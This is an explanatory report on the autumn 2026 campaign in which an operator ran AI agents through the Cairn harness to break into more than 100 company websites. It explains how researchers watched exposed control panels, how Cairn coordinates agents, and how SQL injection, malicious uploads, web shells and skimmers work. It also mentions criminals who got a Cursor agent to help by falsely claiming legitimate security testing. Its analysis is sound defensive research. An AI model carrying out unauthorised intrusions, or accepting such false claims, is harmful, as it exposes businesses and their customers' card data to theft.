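# The October 2026 AI-agent break-ins at more than 100 company websites

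## What happened and the terms needed to follow it

In September and October 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task step by step, checking the result of each action before choosing the next. The hacker targeted e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, and each success cost an estimated $50 in model use. The hacker did little of the work, writing fewer than 100 Chinese characters to describe a preferred way of breaking in and leaving the rest to the agents. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. These figures come from Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story by Raphael Satter.

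The hacker succeeded in more than 100 of more than 1,200 attempts, or about one in twelve. This ratio is rough because Reuters counted attempts by site and successes by company. Eleven failures for every success would be a heavy burden for someone probing by hand, but these failures consumed model usage and very little of the hacker's own time.

### The order of events and the people involved

The campaign came soon after a similar one. On 22 September 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security published *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, a report by its director of threat intelligence, Eyal Sela. Sela (2026) described an operator who had been running AI agents against hundreds of online retailers since July and was still doing so. Sela reported that the software involved included Cairn, which is open-source, meaning that anyone may download its code and run it.

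The Chinese-speaking hacker's campaign began three days later, on 25 September. Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, followed up Gambit's report by searching the open web for Cairn. Around 2 October he started to find unprotected control pages that let him watch attacks in progress. He is the first person known to have seen the campaign, which had been running for about a week. By the end of the week before publication, roughly 16 October, the agents had worked through their 1,200 sites, an average of nearly sixty a day.

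On Monday 19 October, NorForge published its own account, *Inside Cairn* (2026), by Snorre Fagerland, who signs it only as Snorre. Reuters published *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), the original version of Satter's story, the same day. Fagerland had given Reuters his report in advance.

Neither NorForge nor Reuters has named the hacker. Fagerland labels the activity AIA0001. The letters stand for "AI Activity", and the number marks the first of several clusters. A cluster is a set of traces that a researcher believes belong together, and it need not correspond to one person. Satter writes of a single hacker, while Fagerland sometimes writes of an actor and sometimes of a group. Here, "operator" means whoever sets the agents their tasks, whether one person or a group. This operator was one of at least three threat actors misusing Cairn, according to Arghire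 (2026) in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*.

Fagerland has worked in cybersecurity for nearly thirty years, but NorForge sells AI security and benefits commercially from findings like this one, so Reuters' own checks matter. Fagerland's report left out the victims' names. Satter's team independently reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity, identified the victims and wrote to them, and several companies, including Deere, acknowledged an incident. Those replies are stronger confirmation than the review, because Reuters and NorForge both relied on the hacker's own records.

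Cairn's author is known only by the social-media handle le1xia0. In a post on X quoted by Claims Journal, le1xia0 described Cairn as a new kind of multi-agent architecture that "was not designed for hacking attacks" and said harmful use was not the intention. Le1xia0 acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions.

### What "Chinese-speaking" does and does not establish

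"Chinese-speaking" means only that the operator wrote the agents' instructions in Chinese. People also write Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and emigrant communities elsewhere, and someone who wanted to mislead an investigator could have a model translate the instructions. The Tom's Hardware headline *A Chinese hacker used AI agents* inferred a nationality from the language, which neither Satter nor Fagerland did.

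Fagerland saw "no obvious state-sponsored intrusion activity" among the twenty-odd malicious Cairn installations he found, and he judged that their operators all seemed to be after money. The choice of targets supports this for AIA0001, whose operator went after shops and payment systems, apparently to gain lasting access and profit from it later. Fagerland concedes that the finding is much weaker for Cairn's users in general, because he could only see operators careless enough to leave their control pages open, and he assumes that a state's hackers would be more careful.

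A case made public a few weeks later shows why the caution is justified. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, summarised research that Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published as *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers had used Cairn against at least 19 organisations. Seven belonged to the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. These targets suggest spying more than theft, and Unit 42 assessed "with moderate confidence" that the purpose was intelligence collection linked to China.

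The operator in Sela's report also wrote instructions in Chinese, ran Cairn, and stole card data. Within a few months, researchers had described three Cairn operations with Chinese-language instructions, and attributed two to financial motives and one to espionage. The language of the instructions could not have distinguished the financial operations from the espionage. Similarities in language, software and choice of victims also do not prove that Gambit's operator and AIA0001 are the same person.

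### Models, agents, harnesses and tokens

A model is the trained AI system that produces the reasoning and the text. Examples include DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of that name, and Claude, from the American company Anthropic. In ordinary use, a person might paste in a letter from a landlord and ask for a polite reply. The model returns text, and nothing else changes until the person sends the reply.

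An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and choose what to do next. Asked to find a table for four on Friday evening, a model by itself can suggest restaurants, while an agent can open the first restaurant's booking page, find Friday full, try another restaurant, and stop when a confirmation appears. This ability to try something else after a failure makes agents useful for breaking into websites, where most of what an intruder tries will fail.

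The harness is the ordinary software that connects a model to the outside world and supplies its tools, memory and task. A model produces only text. When that text contains a request to open a web page, the harness opens the page and passes the contents back. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works this way. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, the harness lets a Claude model read the files, change them and run the tests.

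Cairn is also a harness. An operator controls it from a web page called the panel, where each task is a project with a starting point and a goal. In the AIA0001 campaign, a project was usually one website to break into. According to Zorz, the operation that Unit 42 studied ran in a loop. The model reviewed what it had confirmed so far, picked one next action and carried it out, and Cairn recorded the result as a new fact. The loop ended when the model judged that it had met the goal, when it ran out of options, or when the operator stopped it. Individual runs lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

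The harness and model are separate, so an operator can change one and keep the other. The attackers in Unit 42's case ran Cairn 25 times, thirteen times with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, eight with DeepSeek V4 Flash and four with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They seem to have switched to Pro when Flash had failed against a target. Knowing that an attack used Cairn is therefore not enough to identify the model behind it. And if a company cuts an operator off from its model, the operator may just switch to a competitor's.

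Companies that run models usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A one-page letter of 300 English words is roughly 400 tokens, and a model can read it for a small fraction of a cent. Agents use far more tokens because the harness typically sends the model the record so far and the result of the last action at each turn of the loop, and a 23-hour run has a great many turns. Token use is therefore the natural way to measure what an attack by agents costs.

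### What intruders leave behind

Intruders who break into a website may lose access once the owner repairs the weakness they used. They therefore often install a web shell, a hidden program on the server that lets them come back and run commands. If the company repairs the original flaw but never looks for a web shell, the intruders can still get back in.

An operator can make placing a web shell the whole goal of a project. Fagerland shows a Cairn project against a major American online retailer that ended with the status "goal met" because it had placed a web shell on the retailer's site. The goal did not require stealing anything. This fits his view that AIA0001 was collecting access in order to make money from it later.

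One common way to make that money is a skimmer, code in a shop's payment page that copies card details as customers type them. The name comes from the devices that criminals fit over the card slots of cash machines and petrol pumps. In both cases the transaction goes through as usual, so the customer has no reason to suspect anything. An intruder who can change the files on a shop's server can add a skimmer in a later visit. In the earlier campaign, Sela found skimmers on the websites of five companies, and separately counted at least 600,000 unexpired card records taken from two.

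### Why a tool for security testing also serves criminals

A penetration test is an attack that the owner of a system has ordered. The company hires specialists, agrees with them which systems they may attack and when, and receives a list of the weaknesses they found, so that it can fix them before anyone hostile finds them. Security people call the hired team a red team. Like a criminal, its members look for a weakness, use it, and see how far into the system it leads, but they have the owner's permission and act differently afterwards.

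Software that automates those steps works equally well with or without permission. Sela's operator had a second harness called Strix, an open-source tool made for AI penetration testing, and ran it 146 times against 138 machines in the last nine days of August 2026. Strix produces reports that help a website's owner fix its weaknesses but also show anyone else how to break in. Some of these reports then became the starting material for attacks with Cairn.

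People disagree about whether Cairn belongs in this class of tools. Sela calls it an autonomous penetration testing engine, and Zorz describes it in much the same way. Fagerland thinks this "not entirely accurate". He describes Cairn as a general problem-solving engine that works step by step towards whatever goal its user has defined, with breaking into websites as one use among many. This agrees with le1xia0's defence and has some bearing on how much blame an author deserves. The distinction hardly matters to a website's owner, because a general engine that accepts "get into this site" as a goal does the same damage as a specialised one. Once the code is public, its author cannot choose who runs it.

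A model could in principle check for permission, because the company that runs it can train it to refuse criminal work. But permission depends on a contract, and a conversation usually contains only the user's claim to have it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026), criminals repeatedly told the agent in Cursor, a commercial AI tool, that they were carrying out legitimate security tests. A model that refused everyone who made that claim would also refuse the many honest testers. Fagerland found a considerable number of apparently legitimate red-team operations on exposed panels during the same search. He could read the targets and instructions, far more than a model receives in a single request, and he still described the panels he identified as criminal only as "likely" malicious.

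## How researchers watched the campaign

Fagerland could follow the campaign in unusual detail because its control pages were unprotected. But most of what he saw was what the agents reported about their own work, and very little came from the websites they attacked.

### From Gambit's report to the open panels

Gambit's team had worked from a single recovered machine, the operator's staging server, which is the computer where an intruder keeps tools and stolen files during an operation. Sela reconstructed the earlier campaign from its contents, which included traces of three harnesses called Hermes, Strix and Cairn. The names were useful to Fagerland because harnesses like these often come with a web page for controlling them, and he knew that users frequently leave such pages unsecured.

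He looked for the pages with Shodan and Censys, search engines that connect to addresses all over the public internet and record how each machine responds. A program tends to respond in much the same way wherever it is installed, so searching for that response returns a list of installations. Cairn's panel is an ordinary web page and is easy to recognise this way.

Most of the harnesses found required a login, but quite a few did not, and Cairn seemed to be among the most neglected. Fagerland's first searches found a handful of open Cairn panels, and further scans over a few days found many more as new ones came online. Fadda (2026) writes in *Dentro Cairn*, an Italian account of the case, that Fagerland came across the panels by chance, but Fagerland describes a deliberate search that followed a specific lead.

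He then sorted the panels. Some were empty, and others looked like demonstrations or the work of honest penetration testers. He considered the remaining panels, more than 20, likely malicious. He told Reuters there were "about two dozen."

A search like this can find a panel that requires a login but can't show what is inside it. The attackers in Unit 42's espionage case had a login page, pictured in Zorz's article, on their Cairn server. Fagerland might have found that server without learning anything about its targets. If the Chinese-speaking hacker also ran panels with a login, the projects on those panels are missing from every published count, so the figure of more than 1,200 attempted sites is best read as a minimum.

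Gambit has no known role in the October case beyond the lead it supplied. In its story, Reuters credits only Fagerland with watching the attacks as they happened. It does not name Sela, and it mentions Gambit only for two earlier findings, the September report and an August one about Russian-speaking extortionists. Sela spoke to Reuters (2026) in August about the extortionists, who had used the coding tool Cursor. He estimated that Cursor's agent probably made them 30 to 50 percent faster.

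### Why fourteen panels became one cluster

Fagerland assigned 14 of the panels to AIA0001. Together they held over 1,100 projects, or about 80 per panel. Reuters reported a slightly higher figure of more than 1,200 sites. Different cut-off dates or projects that covered more than one site could explain the gap.

The evidence that the 14 panels were one operation comes from Fagerland's comparison of their language, targets and instructions, and from where the operator hosted them. The use of Chinese is the weakest evidence, since at least two other Cairn operations used it. The choice of targets is slightly stronger evidence. The projects concentrated on e-commerce and payment systems, mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, but those are three large markets, and online shops attract anyone who wants card data.

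The instructions are harder to dismiss as coincidence. A task that Fagerland calls quite typical describes a set of working online shops in four named countries, all within a fixed range of traffic, and adds that an automated browser has confirmed that each shop accepts orders. Two strangers could easily both decide to attack shops, but they would be unlikely to choose the same four countries, traffic range and preliminary test. If several panels contain tasks that follow this pattern, either one operation filled them or somebody shared the pattern.

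The group seemed to prefer hosting on AS56594, a network run by Cgi Global Limited. "AS" stands for autonomous system, a set of internet addresses under one organisation's control. A hosting network has many customers, so a shared network is weak evidence of a connection between panels, but the evidence is stronger when the panels also share instructions.

Together, the clues make a good case for a common source, but they don't show how many people were involved. A single hacker, a small crew working from one set of instructions, and a supplier who sold ready-made installations to several customers would all leave much the same traces.

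Fagerland's "high confidence" grade for AIA0001 does not settle this either, because it applies to his judgement that the cluster is malicious. He describes the 14 panels only as "likely associated" with the group, so "Confidence: High" beside "Panels: 14" does not mean NorForge was nearly certain that one hacker ran them all.

The judgement that the activity was malicious is much easier to defend than the grouping. However many people were behind the panels, no honest penetration tester could plausibly have contracts with most of a thousand unrelated shops selected by country and traffic.

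If three of the 14 panels belonged to somebody else, the hacker's total would fall by about 240 attempts, at the average of 80 projects per panel, along with any successes among them. The websites in those successes would still have been compromised, so an error in the grouping would weaken the claim about what one hacker can do but barely change the number of companies affected.

### What a panel shows and what it leaves out

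A visitor to an open panel sees much the same information as the operator. For each project, the panel shows the target, the goal, the agents' discoveries so far and the actions they have chosen next. The entries can include weaknesses in the target's website as well as passwords and access keys. They also include the agents' assessment of whether they have got in. Cairn adds to this record as the agents work, so Fagerland could follow intrusions in progress.

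He could not tell from the panel who was operating it, and its language and hosting were only leads. A hosting company may hold payment details or connection logs, but a private researcher cannot force it to release them. Police might be able to, if the company is in a country whose authorities cooperate.

Fagerland also could not see what the campaign cost, because the companies that sell access to models hold the bills. The panels displayed the names the operator had given the agents, some of which contained "deepseek" or "claudecode". Fadda reports Fagerland's caution that such names are clues and cannot confirm which model carried out a particular attack. An operator can change the model behind an agent and forget to change the name. The $5,000 total is therefore Fagerland's estimate, and nobody outside the operation has published an invoice to compare it with.

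The most important gap in the evidence is what happened after a break-in. A project that aims to place a web shell ends once the web shell is there, so it would contain no record if the hacker came back a week later and installed a skimmer by hand, or sold the access to another criminal. Reuters could not determine how far the breaches had led to data theft. Sela could see more in September because he examined a staging server, where stolen files tend to accumulate, and he found card records on it.

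### How far to trust an agent's report of success

A Cairn project ends with the status "goal met" when a model classifies the operator's goal as achieved, and that classification is sometimes wrong. A website may accept an uploaded file, return a success message and then discard the file. A company may run a honeypot, a decoy server made to look vulnerable so that its security staff can study attackers. An agent could report a successful break-in in either case.

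Mistakes in the other direction are possible too. An agent might open a way in, fail to recognise it and give up.

False successes are less likely in this campaign than in, say, an agent's summary of a long document. According to Fadda, Cairn's agents verify the results of their actions. The usual goal, a working web shell, is also easy to verify, because an agent can send the shell a harmless command and check the answer. A goal such as "find valuable data" is much harder to verify, because the model has to decide what counts as valuable. A decoy could still pass the web shell test, and so could a web shell on a machine that belongs to someone other than the intended company.

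Careful investigators separate the agents' claims from their own findings. Sela based his September report on three kinds of evidence. The first was material on the staging server itself, such as stolen data and the tools used to take it. The second was compromises that his team confirmed on live websites, where skimmers were still in place or had left a record in public scanning services. The third was the logs and the AI's own claims. Unit 42 makes a similar distinction in describing a break-in at an American teachers' union. Zorz quotes its researchers as writing that "the framework logged access to" more than one million member records, which attributes the number to Cairn's log. Reuters likewise writes that the agents in one of the October intrusions "reported" tricking a server into running their commands.

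By Sela's grading, an open panel mostly supplies evidence of the third kind. Higher-grade evidence requires looking at the websites themselves, which is harder for AIA0001 than it was for Gambit. A skimmer has to run in the customer's browser, so the shop's website sends it to every visitor and a researcher can find it by loading the payment page. A web shell stays on the server, at an address that usually only the intruder knows. The panel may reveal the address, but a visit may not show whether the web shell is there. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for compromised machines, warns users of its list of hacked websites that a "404" reply, the standard message for a missing page, does not mean that the web shell is absent. A researcher who found a web shell and sent it a command would be operating someone else's server without permission, which is a crime in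 many countries.

Reuters does not report that NorForge tested any of the breached sites directly. Fagerland left out the victims' names, so outsiders cannot check his findings against particular websites. Public confirmation of individual breaches therefore comes from the companies that answered Reuters.

Identifying those companies was probably the simpler part of the reporters' work, since a Cairn project has to specify its target, which was usually a website. But a web address doesn't always lead to the right owner. The engine manufacturer Cummins told Reuters that it was investigating a possible attack on a website run by one of its outside vendors. The agents' record would list this as a break-in at Cummins, although the compromised server may have belonged to the vendor. Reuters does not explain whether its reporters opened the panels themselves or worked from copies.

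Four companies acknowledged an intrusion: Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses that Reuters did not name. Cummins neither confirmed nor denied one. The other victims in the Cairn data did not reply. The four confirmations account for less than 4 percent of the more than 100 reported break-ins.

The four confirmations are better evidence than the percentage suggests, because no company that replied told Reuters the agents were wrong. If half of the agents' claims were false, and companies were equally likely to answer whether or not the claim about them was true, four definite answers would all be confirmations only about one time in sixteen. In practice, a company that had checked its servers and found nothing would have had good reason to say so, while a company with a real breach might prefer silence. That would make four confirmations even more surprising if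 many of the claims were false. But a company that never checked properly would have had nothing to report either way, and four answers is a very small sample.

Most of the reported successes were probably real intrusions of some kind, with an unknown number of errors among them. "More than 100 companies" is still a count of what the agents recorded, and it treats very different intrusions alike. SharkNinja said the hackers had reached a separate site with only product support information, and such a site adds as much to the total as a shop's payment server would.

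### Redaction, warnings and takedowns

Anyone who repeated Fagerland's search could have found the same panels. They described the weaknesses and in some cases contained working passwords, so a second criminal would not have needed AI agents. Fagerland therefore redacted the material heavily and said that he would withhold the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down. He had also found open panels belonging to penetration testers, which exposed lists of weaknesses that clients had paid for and expected to be confidential. He called the testers' practice "highly problematic" but declined to identify them.

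NorForge did publish the name Cairn and the names of the two search engines. A capable criminal could start from those names, much as Fagerland started from Gambit's report. The names could also prompt careless testers to lock their panels and help other researchers look for more victims. With Gambit's report already public, keeping the method secret probably wouldn't have delayed criminals for long.

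By contrast, Reuters named Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins, which had all answered its questions, and left out the companies that had not replied. Whatever the reason, this protected companies that may not have read the message and may still have had a web shell in place.

A successful intrusion typically took almost a day, so a researcher watching a live panel could in principle have warned a company before the agents got in. But someone would have had to find the right contact at dozens of companies every day, in four countries, and persuade each of them that a stranger's warning was genuine. Most of those companies would never have been breached. If several targets had suddenly closed the same weakness, the hacker might also have noticed and put the panels behind a login.

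Warning only the companies that the agents claimed to have entered would have been a much smaller job, about five companies a day over the three weeks. These warnings would have come after the break-ins but could still have prevented much of the harm. If Fagerland is right that AIA0001 was collecting access to exploit later, a company that removed the web shell promptly might have lost nothing more. Reuters does not say whether NorForge had alerted any of the victims before Reuters reporters emailed them, so those emails may have been the first warning some companies received.

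The usual way to take the panels offline is to complain to the hosting company, which can disconnect a customer's server, or to the network that connects the hosting company to the rest of the internet. Because AIA0001 preferred one network, fewer complaints would have been needed. Fagerland withheld the addresses, which implies that at least some panels were still running when he published on 19 October. New ones had been appearing quickly during his search, and anybody can reinstall Cairn from its public code, so a takedown might have delayed the hacker by only a few days. It would also have stopped the researchers from watching the campaign, and any web shells already on the victims' servers would have stayed there until the owners found them.

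## How the hacker set the agents to work and how Cairn ran them

The operator supplied only a set of criteria for choosing shops and a short instruction. Software turned these into more than 1,100 Cairn projects, which the agents then worked through largely by themselves.

### Choosing the shops

In the typical task that Fagerland published in translation, the operator asked for shopping sites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million. The task gives no unit, but people usually count website traffic in monthly visits. That range leaves out very small shops, where few customers pay by card, and the largest retailers, which can afford security staff. If 2% of visits end in a purchase, shops in the range take about 4,000 to 30,000 orders a month. That would be a good supply for someone who meant to copy card details later, though the operator's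 reasons for choosing the range are unknown.

According to the same task, Playwright, a free program that controls a web browser automatically, had already verified that customers could place orders. Developers use it to test their own sites, for example by having it put a product in the basket and go on to the payment page. Running the same test on other people's shops filters out abandoned sites and catalogues without a checkout, and confirms that the remaining shops have a payment page, where a skimmer would go.

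None of this requires an AI agent. Several companies sell estimates of website traffic, and an ordinary script can visit thousands of shops in a day.

Fagerland thinks the operator also used "extensive automation" to feed the tasks into Cairn. The wording of the typical task supports this, because it refers to several sites in four countries, although a project usually targeted a single website. Someone typing a task for one Japanese shop would have no reason to mention Canada, so a program probably took each address from a list and attached the same standard text. The number of projects is weaker evidence, because a person could paste a day's sixty addresses into a web page in about an hour.

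Not every victim met the criteria. SharkNinja's product support site, for example, would have had no checkout to test. The operator may have given Cairn other lists, or the agents may have started at a shop and moved on to the same company's other systems. In at least one intrusion, according to Claims Journal, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application and went looking for related systems.

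### The instruction

The operator described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters (about 60 to 70 English words). In the task, the operator told the agents that the shops were real and took orders, set an objective, and indicated what sort of attack to favour.

The agents could start work from sixty words of instructions, without the questions a new employee would have asked, because they already had most of what they needed. The model had learned in training how websites work and how they commonly fail. Cairn supplied the working procedure, including how to record a finding and how to decide that the task was finished. The operator only had to specify which site to attack and what result to aim for. The text contained nothing specific to any one shop, so the operator could reuse it for a thousand.

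The attackers in Unit 42's espionage case were just as brief. They often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, according to Zorz. But one task, aimed at a supplier of semiconductor equipment, included the addresses of the company's remote-access system, group names and shared passwords for several sites, all of which someone must have gathered beforehand. An attacker who wants one particular company has good reason to prepare this way. The operator behind AIA0001 had a long list of interchangeable shops, so it made more sense to let most attempts fail than to research any of the targets.

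### Facts, intents and hints

A cairn is a heap of stones that walkers build to mark a route for others. The project's page, oritera's *Cairn*, similarly describes each new finding as a stepping stone. Oritera is the account that publishes the code.

A project's origin is what the operator knows at the start, such as a website's address. The goal is a condition that the agents can recognise when they reach it. The route between them is unknown, and oritera describes finding it as a directed search through a "near-infinite state space". The state is everything the agents have established so far, and each discovery changes it, opening some possibilities and closing others. The search is "directed" because the agents pick steps that seem likely to bring them closer to the goal, rather than trying every possible one.

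The agents share their results on a blackboard, a record that all the agents on a project can read. It contains facts, intents and hints. A fact is a finding that an agent has confirmed. An intent is a direction that an agent has proposed but nobody has tried yet. A human can add a hint at any time, and the agents take it into account when they next read the board.

At the start of a project, one agent tries to solve the whole problem directly. If that fails, an agent reads the entire board and decides whether the goal has been reached. If not, that agent can propose new intents. Other agents each claim one intent, carry it out and report one fact. This cycle repeats until the project ends. No agent has a permanent role, so one that has just explored an intent may do the planning next.

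Cairn runs existing coding tools, such as Claude Code, as its workers and has no agents of its own. Each worker receives a prompt and returns its result in a fixed format. A program called the dispatcher schedules the work and writes the results to the board. The dispatcher and the server that stores the board are ordinary software, so all judgement about what to try next and whether an attempt worked comes from the model.

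Each project has a separate board, so if the agents find a weakness in one shop's software, Cairn does not pass it on to the agents attacking another shop with the same software. The operator would have to add it to the instruction.

### A network fault, step by step

Suppose an office uses Cairn to find a fault in its computer network. The origin is that computers on the second floor have kept losing their connection to the company's file server since Monday. The goal is for every computer on the floor to stay connected for a full working day.

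The first agent checks the file server, the obvious explanation. The server has run all week without interruption, and this goes on the board as a fact. An agent then reads the board and proposes three intents: test the first floor, inspect the second floor's cabling, and compare a computer that has lost its connection with one that still works. Three agents take one intent each and work at the same time. They report that the first floor has no problem, that the cabling is sound, and that the disconnected computers have different network settings from the others.

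Computers in an office normally receive their settings from a central device, so an agent proposes finding out where the wrong settings come from. Meanwhile, the office manager remembers that a colleague brought in a small wireless router from home on Monday, and adds this to the board as a hint. An agent locates the router, confirms that it has been sending its own settings to nearby computers, and disconnects it from the network. The computers pick up the correct settings and reconnect. After a full working day without a fault, an agent reads the board and declares the goal met.

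The agents would probably have found the router without the hint, but later. The two unsuccessful intents were also useful because they ruled out the first floor and the cabling.

A break-in project follows the same course. Fagerland's report includes the diagram Cairn drew of the attack on a major American online retailer. In the diagram, some paths from the origin fail and one reaches the goal.

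### Why the agents do not lose the thread

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that works alone for a day soon exceeds the limit, because every web page it opens and every error message it receives adds text. To stay within the limit, harnesses usually cut or summarise the oldest material. The agent may then lose its reason for rejecting an idea ten hours earlier and try the idea again.

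A Cairn agent starts with a fresh prompt and reads the board. In the office example, the board records that the cabling is sound, but not the hundreds of measurements behind that conclusion. The agent that took the measurements can stop without the others losing anything they need. If an agent crashes, the project loses only one line of exploration. Several agents can work side by side because each claims an intent before starting.

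The agents never send each other messages. Oritera calls this arrangement stigmergy, biologists' term for how ants and termites coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings. AI researchers were already using the blackboard design for speech recognition in the 1970s.

*An Accidental Blackboard*, a September 2026 article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a software team that discovered the benefits of a shared record by chance. The team had told its coding agents to submit their changes to a shared store very often, and the agents could follow one another's progress through these changes. But the frequent submissions overloaded the system that tested the code, so the team switched to submitting only larger, finished pieces, and the agents lost their continuous updates. The author has since begun building a separate blackboard for agents. This is one team's experience,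 not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a shared record helps agents even when nobody designed it for that purpose.

### Where the design fails

The method depends on the facts being true. Oritera defines a fact as a "confirmed, objective finding", but the agent that makes the finding is also the one that confirms it. The server only keeps the record consistent. Suppose an agent inspected the office cabling during a quiet lunch hour and missed a cable that fails under heavy use. Every later agent would read that the cabling was sound and look elsewhere. Entries are kept short to make the board readable, so those agents would not see how weak the test was.

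The most important fact in a break-in project is the last one, that the agents have got in. NorForge checked some of these claims outside the panels. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), a summary of Fagerland's findings, reports that the researchers directly verified examples of compromise, including access tools present on attacked sites. This is better evidence than a panel can give, but it covers only examples, so the share of false successes among the hundred or so remains unknown.

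The agents have trouble recognising dead ends. They can't easily tell a website with no weakness they can reach from one whose weakness they haven't found yet. Cairn has no measure of how far a project is from its goal, and a model reading the board can nearly always suggest something else to try. Most of the campaign's projects never reached their goal, and some of the agents probably spent many hours on sites where there was nothing to find, but an operator with a thousand other projects could ignore those failures.

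Meeting a badly chosen goal can be worth very little. If the office had asked only for every computer to be connected, restarting them all might have met the goal for an hour and left the router in place. The usual goal in the AIA0001 campaign was a working web shell, regardless of what was on the server, so agents could meet it on a site with no card details to steal. Radar Digital also notes that groups of Cairn users had different criteria for a completed operation, so the success rate on one group's panels can't be compared with another's.

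### Where Cairn came from

According to Oritera's page, Cairn first ran as a complete system at the second AI penetration testing challenge held by Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The contest drew 610 teams with 1,345 participants. Cairn's developers got it running at four in the morning on the day of the contest. It was the only entry to solve all 54 problems, but it finished third. The page does not explain the ranking, though contests of this kind often reward speed as well as the number of solutions.

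The perfect contest score is a poor guide to how Cairn would perform against real websites. Contest organisers build a solution into every problem, so a persistent search has something to find, but an online shop may have no flaw to exploit. The AIA0001 agents got into about one in twelve of the sites they tried, though they may have used different models from the contest entry.

Cairn's public code seems to date from about April 2026. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, an entry in a directory of open-source software, listed the project as one month old in late May, when 1,212 users had bookmarked it. By August, the attackers in Unit 42's case were running it against real organisations.

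Oritera presents Cairn as a general-purpose engine for any problem with a known start, a clear test of success and an unknown path between them. The page lists penetration testing, mathematical proofs, research into software flaws and capture-the-flag contests as possible uses. In these contests, players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. A later copy of the page, also titled *Cairn*, links to le1xia0's X account and to two articles about the project, one reviewing the contest and the other describing a move from penetration testing to general problem solving. A disclaimer on the page forbids using Cairn on any system without clear permission from its owner and makes users solely responsible for what they do with it.

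The page only partly supports le1xia0's later defence that Cairn was not meant for hacking attacks. Cairn's design is general, with no predefined roles and no fixed sequence of steps for a break-in. But the page also describes penetration testing as the first field in which Cairn proved itself, and its example goals are gaining command access to a machine and capturing a flag. Breaking into computers with the owner's consent was therefore an intended use from the start.

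According to Zorz, the attackers Unit 42 described ran a modified version of Cairn with a set of skills for exploiting weaknesses, which the public project lacks. It is unclear whether the operator behind AIA0001 made similar changes.

### How much the agents did without a person

Fagerland told Reuters that his discovery was real-life evidence that AI agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Fadda writes that no human steered the attack after the operator pressed "enter". Both statements cover only the intrusion. The campaign also involved choosing the targets, setting the goal and, if the plan worked, making money from the access.

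A person must have chosen the four countries, the range of traffic and the working checkout. Software then tested the shops and probably created the projects. This part of the campaign was therefore heavily automated, but apparently with ordinary scripts like those criminals had long before AI agents. Nobody outside the operation has described seeing the selection process, so the evidence for it comes from the text of the tasks.

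The operator chose the goal, although doing so took very little work. The agents chose their own intermediate steps, but the panels contain no sign that they chose to attack online shops or collect web shells.

The claim that the agents acted autonomously is strongest for the intrusions. The agents started nearly sixty projects a day, and a typical successful one took 23 hours. An operator working ten hours a day could have given each project only about ten minutes, which is too little to direct the agents step by step.

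By the same arithmetic, the operator could have helped in a few chosen cases. About five projects a day succeeded, and an operator who watched for promising ones could have spent two hours on each. Helping would have been easy, because a hint is just a short text added to the board, but anyone reading the panel could have seen it. Fagerland watched the panels for about two weeks and described the intrusions as free of human intervention, which is reasonable evidence that hints were at least uncommon. A count of the hints in the successful projects would be better evidence than his general statement.

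An operator can also intervene without leaving a hint, by stopping a project and restarting it with a better instruction. Radar Digital mentions interrupted projects in its account of the costs, but does not say whether a person or a technical fault interrupted them. Someone also had to rent servers, install Cairn, pay for the models and keep the 14 panels running, and none of that work appears in the record of an individual project.

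Whether the operator spent a few minutes on each site or none makes little difference to the companies under attack. Zorz points out that an attacker's working hours used to limit how many targets one person could pursue at once. In Unit 42's case, one operator or a small team attacked 19 organisations in parallel within two weeks. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, quotes Andy Piazza of Palo Alto Networks as saying that tools like Cairn let attackers "hit more targets faster".

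There is no comparable evidence that agents turned the access into money. After the agents placed a web shell, someone would still have had to decide which servers were worth returning to, install skimmers or find a buyer for the access, and turn any stolen card numbers into cash. Agents might be able to do some of this. Claims Journal reported that another hacker Fagerland observed tried to get AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

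## How the agents broke in

An online shop has to accept information from strangers, such as search terms, addresses and sometimes uploaded photos or documents. In his account of Fagerland's findings, Fadda names two weaknesses, SQL injection and malicious uploads. Both arise when a website handles this information carelessly and runs it as a command or a program.

### The kinds of weakness

SQL is the language that most websites use to query their databases. When a customer searches a shop for "kettle", the website puts the word into a query and sends it to the database. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor to a badly written site types text that the database treats as part of the query, and can use this to extract customer records or an administrator's login details. Programmers have known about SQL injection since the late 1990s and know how to prevent it, but old or hastily written code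 is often still vulnerable.

A shop's website may have an upload form that lets customers attach a photo to a review or a document to a trade account application. The website should accept only the file types it expects and store the files where the server will not run them. If it does neither, a visitor can upload a program and get the server to run it. That program can be a web shell, so one such flaw may be enough to meet the usual goal of an AIA0001 project. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit WooCommerce Wholesale Lead Capture Flaw to Plant PHP Web Shells* (2026) describes attackers using a flaw of this kind in an add-on for WooCommerce, a popular program for running online shops. The attacks took place in September and have no known connection to AIA0001.

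An intruder can also combine the two. A database flaw may reveal an administrator's password, which may give access to an upload form that customers never see.

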